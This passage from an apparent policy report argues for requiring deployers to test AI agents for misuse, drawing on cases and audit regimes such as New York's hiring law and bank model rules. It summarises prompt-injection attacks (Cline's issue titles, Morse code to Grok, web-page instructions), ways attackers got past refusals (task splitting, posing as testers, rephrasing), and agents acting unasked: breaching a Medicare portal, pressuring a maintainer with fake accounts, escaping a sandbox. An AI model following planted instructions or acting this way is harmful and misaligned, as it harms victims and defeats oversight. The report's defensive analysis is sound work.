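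The missing results do not prove that companies skipped the tests. Staufer and colleagues distinguish facts they could not find from features they confirmed an agent lacked. A company may keep its results private because they would help attackers or could be used against it in court. It may also show them to business customers in confidence. The Index recorded facts about agents, not their underlying models, so a company that relied on its supplier's tests could appear to have nothing to report.

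Even so, unpublished results are of little use to outsiders. An airline that has lost money to refund fraud can't tell whether the deployer tested the agent, and the travel firm can't rely on a developer's test it has never seen.

Many companies publish evidence that doesn't show whether their agents can be misused. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer complains that many of them "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model. Companies that sell agents to businesses tend to point to certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how an organisation manages information security. Such a certificate might reassure the travel firm that its supplier protects customer data, but wouldn't show whether a fraudster could use the agent to collect refunds. The researchers found no information on 66% of the Index's eight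 safety facts for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

The 2026 revisions to the Index did not change its main result. The number of items with no public information rose from 198 in Cambridge's announcement to 227 in the later version, but the number of system cards stayed at four. According to the Index's website, safety evaluations of the agent itself have been disclosed for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. The cut-off date also stayed the same, so the Index does not cover agents launched in 2026, including those on Claude Managed Agents.

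### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues describe three of the agents in more detail. Of these three, the companies that controlled more of their agent generally published more.

| | ChatGPT agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | mostly outside suppliers, judging by the Index's general findings | OpenAI |
| Scaffold | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot, with templates that the customer fills in |
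| Setting | OpenAI's virtual computer | Perplexity's browser | the customer's business, on HubSpot's platform |
| Published tests of the agent | system card | none found | mention of a penetration test, without method or results |

OpenAI could test ChatGPT agent almost as customers would use it, because it controlled the model, the tools and the computer the agent worked on, though it could not control the websites the agent would visit. The agent's system card covers, among other subjects, attempts to get around the safeguards and help with cyberattacks and with biological and other weapons.

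Perplexity controls the Comet browser but probably not the training of most of the models inside it. Comet has more autonomy than ChatGPT agent. Once given a task, it carries on without asking for approval, and the user cannot easily step in. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack Comet, including instructions on web pages that it could carry out as commands. These outside researchers did not need access to the inside of a model to find the weaknesses, so Perplexity did not need it to look for them either.

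HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses create their own agents by filling in templates, so three companies may share responsibility for one agent. Suppose the travel firm used Breeze to answer complaints and set the agent to start whenever an email arrived. OpenAI would know how the model behaves and HubSpot would know how the templates work, but only the travel firm would know who can write to the mailbox and which customer records the agent can read. By default, Breeze requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically can act without approval.

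HubSpot and the travel firm would both be deployers in this example. A law would have to specify which one must test the agent. Otherwise, each could reasonably assume the other had done it. HubSpot could test a typical configuration once for thousands of customers, and each customer would then test only its own changes.

### Testing that companies don't publish

A survey of deployers could show how many test their agents for misuse in private, but surveys of business use tend not to cover this. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure measures adoption, and a company can experiment with an agent for months without testing it for misuse. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such reports are prone to hype and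 conflicts of interest.

Any estimate of how many deployers test for misuse is a guess unless a survey has asked what harm the testers tried to cause, and whether they were the company's own staff, the developer or a specialist. A company that had only checked that its agent gives polite answers would probably say yes if asked whether it "tests its agents for safety". The survey's sponsor would matter too, since a firm that sells security tests benefits from a finding that few companies run them.

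### Misuse when one company is both developer and deployer

Reports of misuse provide more direct evidence. For each case, the useful question is whether the deployer could have found the weakness before launch. These are the main cases:

| Case | Developer | Deployer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic (same company) | users, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state |
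| Antigravity, 2025 | Google | Google (same company) | outsiders, possibly researchers |
| Instagram account recovery, 2026 | Meta, though reports do not name the model | Meta (same company) | users |
| Cline's issue sorter, 2026 | Anthropic | Cline | an unknown outsider |
| Bankr's wallet agent, 2026 | xAI for Grok; unnamed for Bankr's own bot | Bankr | an unknown outsider |
| An AI vendor's evaluation system, 2026 | unnamed | an unnamed AI vendor | a Russian-speaking criminal |

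The espionage case is the best documented of the first three. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded a few times. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included scanning networks, writing attack code, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data. It also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

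The attackers built software that split each break-in into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They also pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic could have tried both tricks before launch, and pretending to work in security is among the first things a red team would think of. But the result would have been hard to act on, because honest security testers ask for the same help, and a model that refused them all would have been less useful to defenders.

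The group's sustained pattern of activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually exposed it. Testing Anthropic's monitoring might therefore have been more useful than testing the model's refusals. Testers could have run a mock campaign and measured how long it went unnoticed. Since Anthropic was both developer and deployer, a duty on developers that covered their own products would have been enough to require such a test.

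Such attacks no longer need a skilled team. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice used the two coding agents to breach 14 companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes state spies, criminal gangs and lone activists using similar methods between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases it describes involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it.

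In the Antigravity case, hidden instructions on a website led Google's agent to steal a user's login details and code and send them out, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They cite a write-up by the security company PromptArmor but name no victim, so the case may have been a demonstration and not a crime. Either way, Google could have found the weakness with a standard hijacking test, which involves planting instructions on a test page and checking whether any data leaves the machine.

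The attack on Meta took even less technical skill. Meta's support assistant helped people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions spread on Telegram for getting the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account, which let the attacker reset the password. Attackers briefly defaced the account of the Obama White House. PointGuard AI's *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts* reports that the attacks ran from mid-April to 31 May 2026 and that Meta put the number of affected accounts at no more than 20,225.

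Someone at Meta could have found this weakness in minutes by asking the assistant to add an address to a colleague's account. The fault was in the permissions. In Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift says that Meta gave the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The model did not need to know anything dangerous, so an evaluation of its knowledge of weapons or hacking would not have revealed the fault.

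Meta's case is therefore a good reason to test finished agents, but it gives little support for limiting a testing duty to companies that buy their models from someone else. Even a company with thousands of AI specialists can overlook a simple weakness in how it connects a model to its own systems.

### Misuse of services that other companies deploy

The clearest evidence for requiring deployers to test their agents for misuse comes from Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort its problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent that read it could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

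According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this gave an attacker a route to the company's release system:

1. The attacker submits a report with instructions to the agent in its title.
2. The agent follows them and runs the attacker's code. It has no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shares a cache (a store of temporary files) with the software that prepares new releases every night.
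3. The attacker's code floods the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly software loads the altered files, which gives the attacker access to the credentials that Cline uses to publish its product.

On 17 February 2026, somebody used one of those credentials to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, the free agent scaffold, on the computers of people who downloaded it. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. By then people had downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data, but somebody with the same access could have distributed much more harmful software.

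A test could have found the weakness, since the security researcher Adnan Khan found it before the attack. He reported it to Cline on 1 January, eleven days after Cline had set up the agent. According to his note, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he confirmed the prompt injection on a copy of Cline's project, not on the real one. Cline could have tested a copy in the same way before launch.

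Anthropic was badly placed to run this test. It could measure how often Claude follows instructions in a report's title, but Cline had decided to let strangers write to the agent, let the agent run commands, and keep its cache where the release software would use it. A less expert tester might have found only the first step and missed the route through the cache, but finding that step would have been enough to justify taking away the agent's ability to run commands.

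But Cline did not act on Khan's report for more than five weeks. It removed the agent on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan making the weakness public. It then tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one working. A law that required Cline to test, but not to deal with the results, might not have prevented the attack, even if the testing had produced a good report.

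In the Bankr case, two AI systems each did roughly what their makers had designed them to do. Bankr runs a bot that manages cryptocurrency wallets and takes commands from posts on X. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026, an attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's reconstruction in *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok translated the message in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred the money.

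OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first sent the wallet a digital token that helped unlock its transfer functions, and later returned about 80% of the money. Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. These accounts are less reliable than Cline's because the attacker deleted the original message and AI software wrote the OECD's summary.

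If they are broadly right, Bankr should have done the testing. A test of Grok would have shown that it can read Morse code, which is harmless in most settings. That ability became dangerous because Bankr accepted a chatbot's public posts as payment orders. A tester could have found the weakness by asking Grok to repeat a command to transfer a few cents. The lasting loss was perhaps $30,000 to $40,000, less than the $50,000 cost of a full test in the earlier worked example, but this one check would have taken an hour or two.

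Anthropic describes the third case only briefly. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies began attacking AI companies. The criminal planted instructions in the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations, and the system revealed its credentials. These included keys to several developers' models, and the criminal used the keys to continue the attacks at the vendor's expense. The criminal tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access to one.

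The vendor could have tested for this by giving the system a fake key and trying to extract it. Anthropic does not explain exactly how the system processed the planted instructions, so it's unclear how hard this test would have been. The case suggests that deployers should expect attackers to look for such weaknesses systematically. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to hijack agents through the material the agents read.

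### Misuse that a deployer's test would miss

In other cases, criminals used a company's access to a model even though the company's agent had no flaw that a misuse test would reveal. Companies access a developer's model through a paid account with a secret key, which some leave in an app or in public code. One French-speaking activist collected such keys and used them for a month to attack European political parties, media outlets and their suppliers. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The activity appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners.

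If the travel firm left its key in its phone app, an ordinary search of the app for secrets would find it, but testing the agent with attempted refund frauds would not. Thieves who took the key would use the model directly, bypassing every limit the firm had placed on its agent. A duty to test agents for misuse would therefore have to work alongside ordinary security rules, which many deployers already have to follow.

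A testing duty also fails when the deployer intends the misuse. Anthropic removed an account it linked to an Istanbul technology company, which had used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections and sold access to it. The platform ran more than 1,000 fake social media accounts and targeted voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. When Claude refused some requests, the operators rephrased them in milder terms and carried on. Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems and saw no evidence that the campaign had reached a genuine audience.

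### What the cases leave out

These cases are not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. Separately, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on what Anthropic detected and doesn't measure how much misuse took place through deployers' products.

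Large developers have staff who investigate misuse and publish reports, but a small deployer may never notice that a customer is using its agent for fraud. If it does notice, it has little reason to tell anyone. Cline's detailed account is unusual, and the company wrote it after a researcher and an attacker had already made the problem public. Hijackings of coding tools and thefts of cryptocurrency may also be easier to spot than slow refund fraud, where each false claim looks like an ordinary one.

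Hindsight is another problem. After an attack, it is easy to describe the test that would have prevented it, but a tester beforehand has to choose among hundreds of possibilities. In Cline's case, Khan's report is good evidence against this objection because it came before the attack. The objection is weak for Meta, since an obvious test of an account recovery service is whether a stranger can take over an account. It has more force for Bankr, where the tester would have had to foresee an attack through another company's chatbot.

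The known harm from third-party deployers' agents in these cases is also modest. The two 2026 cases with named deployers led to an unwanted installation of harmless software and a theft that the attacker mostly reversed. The 2026 cases do show that deployers' own choices create real risk, which supports cheap, specific tests of what an agent can reach and who can instruct it. They do not yet show that every deployer should pay for a full red-team exercise.

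### Harm that no person intended

Some of the best-known incidents of 2026 were not misuse. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

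In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

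In both cases, the agent attacked a target nobody had asked it to attack. To predict these incidents, testers would have had to give the agent an innocent task, not a criminal's, and watch whether it broke into something along the way. Neither case involved a company that had built a product on someone else's model, so they are little help in deciding how to divide duties between developers and deployers.

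They are still indirectly relevant, because some of the same precautions help against both kinds of harm. An agent that cannot reach other companies' systems cannot attack them, whether a criminal tells it to or it tries to on its own while pursuing a goal. The travel firm learns something about both risks if it tests whether its agent can visit sites outside an approved list.

Testing can also cause such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) describes an October breach at WorkOS, which supplies software to other developers. A researcher later came forward and explained that an agent had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, entered an internal sales tool at WorkOS and retrieved customer records. The agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for automated security testing that criminals have also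 used in deliberate attacks.

The British incident also began in an evaluation. If a law made thousands of deployers test their agents, some would test carelessly, on live systems or with an open internet connection. The travel firm can test for refund fraud at little risk by using a dummy payment system and invented customers. A deployer that tests whether its coding agent can break into computers needs much stricter isolation, and may be safer leaving that test to a specialist.

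## How earlier duties to test bought-in systems have worked

No law yet requires deployers in general to run misuse evaluations, so there is no direct evidence of how such a duty would work. The closest evidence comes from older rules that require organisations to check systems they have bought. Unlike Colorado's repealed assessment requirement, these rules have applied in practice.

| Duty | Who must check | Who decides whether the duty applies | Independent tester | Penalty |
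|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's bias audits | the employer | the employer, at first | required every year | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| GDPR impact assessments | the organisation in charge of the personal data | the same organisation, guided by regulators' lists | not required | up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| American guidance on banks' models | the bank | the bank, by judging how much the model matters | expected, but may be bank staff | none for departing from the guidance alone |
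| EU penetration tests in finance | selected financial firms | the regulator | usually from outside the firm | set by national law |

### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 bans employers in New York City from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The council passed the law on 10 November 2021 and the mayor returned it unsigned, according to the certificate with New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

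The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected group)

If the software advances 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. But according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action if the results look bad. Other discrimination laws still apply.

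The duty falls on the employer, even though most employers lease the software. If a New York company bought the travel firm's recruitment agent, the company, not the travel firm, would have to make sure that an auditor had tested it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason: a city can regulate employers within its borders, but not software companies based elsewhere.

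As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the software's inner workings or training data. The city's rules don't help much. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the software's decisions and the applicants' sex and race, without seeing any code. But an auditor who finds that the software favours men may be unable to tell why.

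A vendor may hire an independent auditor and share the audit with its customers. The audit can pool records from many employers, but an employer may rely on pooled records only if it contributed its own or is using the software for the first time. The employer remains responsible either way. Requiring employers to contribute records is sensible because it means the auditor examines their own use of the software. But the exception for new users undermines this condition when a test would be most useful, before anyone has been rejected.

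### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

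These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York.

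Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders find no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. This problem is the most important lesson from New York for a duty on deployers of AI agents. If the travel firm had to test its agent only when the agent played a "substantial" part in payments, the firm could decide that the agent's part was not substantial, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. Wright and colleagues would base the law's scope on what the software is for, not on how the employer says it uses the results. Purpose is a poor guide to the danger of misuse, so the equivalent for agents would be to base the duty on a fact such as whether the agent can spend money or run code.

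Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance of paying that maximum, the expected penalty is $5,475, which would not persuade a large company to publish a low ratio.

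### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. The audits appeared in 44 reports and covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Bad results were less rare than in the earlier sample, and some employers were evidently willing to publish them. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain many ratios.

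The quality of the audits is more worrying. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and the city sets no requirements for test data. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and others used data that gave every group the same selection rate. These audits comply with the rules but show almost nothing about how the software treats people.

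Real records had gaps too. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

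*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

Suppose the software selected 40 of 100 known women and half of the men, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/150, if none of the 50 were selected, to 90/150, if all were, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Where auditors disclosed the missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

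Shared audits made it harder to learn about a particular employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on the interview software HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analyses. This may have been legal, because the law allows employers to pool records. But a reader who wanted to know how the software affected Pfizer's applicants often could not tell how many of the records, if any, came from Pfizer.

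The law's independence rules exclude auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped to develop the software or have a financial interest in either company. The audited company can still choose and pay its auditor, and auditors do not need the city's approval. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had reported a failure.

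Good experimental evidence from another field suggests that how auditors are paid matters. In a trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory ordinarily chose and paid its own environmental auditor. In the trial, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial made several changes at once, so it can't show which had the most effect, but New York adopted none of them.

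### Enforcement in New York

New York City relied on complaints to find employers that broke the law. This was a strange choice, because rejected candidates seldom know which software an employer used or how much it affected the decision. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

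The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The department was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found those that had published nothing.

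Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect tougher enforcement. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, use technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to set up a process to find violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had read the law as not allowing the department to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department can.

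Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making. More inspectors would help it deal with bad audits and missing notices, but they would still have to argue with each employer about whether its software was covered.

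### Impact assessments under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required impact assessments since 2018, and the UK kept the requirement after leaving the EU. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If the planned use is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must first describe the use, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

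A supplier that handles the data for the controller, called a processor, must help with the assessment as far as it has the relevant information. European regulators' 2017 guidelines allow a product's maker to prepare an assessment that informs its customers, but a controller that buys the product remains responsible for assessing its own use. The travel firm could therefore use its developer's account of how the model stores conversations, but would have to assess its own mailbox full of passport scans.

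Nobody knows how often organisations carry out data protection impact assessments properly, because the GDPR does not make them publish the assessments or, in most cases, send them to anyone. Regulators and courts mainly see the ones that attract a complaint or an investigation. The British government admitted in July 2020 that it had launched even its Covid-19 contact tracing programme, a prominent public project, without completing an assessment.

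In 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat. Snap had assessed the risks before launch, but Britain's Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found the assessment inadequate, especially on the risks to children aged 13 to 17. Snap then wrote a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. So a regulator can make the deployer of a chatbot look harder at its risks, but this one did so only after millions of people had access to the chatbot.

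The other case concerned face recognition software that South Wales Police had bought and used in public places. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's impact assessment was deficient and that the force had breached a separate duty, under equality law, by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to give details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court said this might be understandable, but the police still had to meet their duty and could not delegate it. A deployer with a legal duty to test may therefore breach that duty if it buys a product it cannot examine.

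A large enough customer can refuse to accept a supplier's secrecy. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office for the central government. The assessors studied the data the software sent to Microsoft and found eight high risks to privacy. Microsoft changed the software and its contract, and the ministry published the results, which other organisations could then use. This is probably the best example of a customer's duty improving a supplier's product. But it depended on the customer having hundreds of thousands of users, and a travel firm could hardly expect the same attention from its developer.

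These are mostly written analyses, like the assessments under Article 27 of the AI Act, and a company can complete one without anyone attacking the system.

### Banks and models they cannot see inside

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which transactions look suspicious. They buy many of these models, and vendors often keep the details secret. In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance that became the standard reference on checking banks' models. The supervisors expected a bank to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested its product, and to validate the bank's own use of it.

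The supervisors replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 but kept the main idea. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows for cases where a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methods. The bank, or an outside expert working for it, should still learn what it can about the model's design and the data behind it, compare the model's output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring the model. If the bank has adapted the model, it should justify and evaluate the changes. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank needs to use the model sooner, it should consider limiting that use.

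A bank can learn a lot this way. Suppose it buys a credit model that predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, and 450 of them default. The bank then knows, without having seen the code, that the model underestimated defaults by a third. It can also run a rival model on the same borrowers and compare the predictions.

Under the guidance, banks should have "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. New York's law gives independent auditors no such standing. They can report that hiring software is biased but cannot make the employer act.

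Inspection has been much stronger in banking than in New York. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank sent teams to examine models that large banks used to calculate their capital. In 200 investigations at 65 banks, the teams found more than 5,800 shortcomings, and the resulting decisions raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Banks must hold capital against these assets, so the increase was expensive. The banks had already validated the models, most of which were their own rather than vendors' products. The result still suggests that even well-funded companies with a duty to test will miss a lot, or judge themselves too leniently, if no expert checks their work.

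American supervisors have moved the other way. The 2026 guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Departing from it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Banks will probably keep much of their validation work, since a faulty credit model loses them money, but they have less reason to look for faults that harm only other people.

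The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It tells banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need. A bank that buys an agent to handle customers' payments therefore gets less specific advice about testing it than a bank that buys a traditional credit-scoring model.

### How far the comparison holds for misuse

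Hiring software and credit models produce thousands of ordinary decisions, which is why a customer can test them from records. Misuse is rarer, and it leaves few records before launch or none. Suppose one in 50,000 of the travel firm's bookings is part of a refund fraud. If an auditor examined 10,000 bookings chosen at random, the chance of finding no fraud at all would be:

(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 82%

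An audit modelled on New York's would usually find nothing wrong with the agent. The rate of misuse could also change suddenly, because criminals share methods that work, whereas borrowers do not generally cooperate to defeat a credit model. Banks already have this problem with models that detect money laundering. They can count false alerts, but their records do not identify the laundering that a model misses.

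Testers must therefore create the misuse themselves, which gives them more discretion than an auditor has with an impact ratio. Two honest auditors with the same records should get nearly the same ratio, but two red teams can get very different results, as the hijacking experiments showed. A company that wants a good result can hire the weaker team. If some auditors in New York could satisfy the law with random numbers, a loosely worded duty to "test for misuse" would be even easier to satisfy.

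Publishing test results is also less useful for misuse than for bias. New York's lawmakers hoped that job seekers would read the audits and avoid biased employers. An airline cannot avoid a fraudster's bookings by reading the travel firm's test report, and a detailed report would help the fraudster. A regulator would have to see the details in confidence, so competent inspection matters more than it does for bias.

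Misuse is easier to test for in some respects. The travel firm can try the fraud on a copy of its service before launch, without knowing anybody's race or waiting a year for enough records. If the attempt works, there is little room to dispute what that means, and an inspector can repeat it in an afternoon.

The closest precedent with a real adversary is again in finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required certain financial firms to undergo penetration tests at least every three years. Skilled testers attack the firm's live systems using the methods of real criminals. Regulators choose which firms are tested, so banks cannot exempt themselves the way employers in New York can. The tests must also cover relevant services that the firm buys from technology suppliers.

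The act also covers suppliers that serve many customers. If separate tests could endanger the supplier's other customers, the supplier may hire an outside tester for a pooled test of several financial firms, directed by one of those firms. Each firm stays fully responsible for meeting its own duty. The scheme is meant for institutions whose failure could disturb the financial system, and it is too new to have much of a record, but it shows that lawmakers can let a supplier arrange an adversarial test without relieving its customers of their duty.

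## When the developer tests or runs the agent for the deployer

The law could let an AI developer test agents for its customers, as technology suppliers are allowed to do in European finance. It would then have to specify how the developer's work counts towards the deployer's duty and who is responsible if that work is poor. Otherwise, if a test misses a way to steal refunds from an airline, the developer and the travel firm that deployed the agent may blame each other for the airline's loss.

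Whether the deployer delegates testing to the developer or relies on the developer's tests, the deployer keeps the duty to test. Lawmakers could instead transfer that duty to whichever company controls the agent's configuration, or give both companies a duty and divide the tests by layer.

| Arrangement | Who performs the test | Who pays | Who signs | Who answers for a bad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
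| Delegation | the developer or another tester, on the deployer's actual agent | the deployer | the deployer | the deployer, which may have a claim against the tester |
| Reliance | the developer, on a configuration it chose | the developer, which can recover the cost through its prices | the developer signs the results; the deployer signs that they fit its agent | the deployer if the results did not fit; the developer if they were wrong and a law or contract holds it to them |
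| Transfer | the company that controls the configuration | the same company | the same company | the same company |
| Joint duty | each company, on its own layer | each company | each company | each company, for its own layer |

These are sensible defaults, and a contract could change some of them, especially who pays.

### Delegation and reliance

Colorado's repealed 2024 act let a deployer complete an impact assessment itself or delegate it to "a third party contracted by the deployer" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The advantage of delegating is that an expert examines the agent that customers will use. But each deployer has to pay for its own test, and a developer with thousands of customers might not have enough staff to test every customer's agent.

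Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, a deployer may "in similar cases" rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider has carried out. The deployer must still send the results to the authorities and update the information if circumstances change.

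The article doesn't define "similar". Two cities might buy the same welfare agent for the same purpose, but one might let it pay out ten times as much money without approval. Their rights assessments could reasonably look alike, but neither city could learn much about its possible losses from the other's test for false claims. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, notes that there has been little experience with human rights assessments for AI and limited debate about how to do them. Without an agreed method, a deployer will struggle to tell whether the provider's assessment covers what its own would have.

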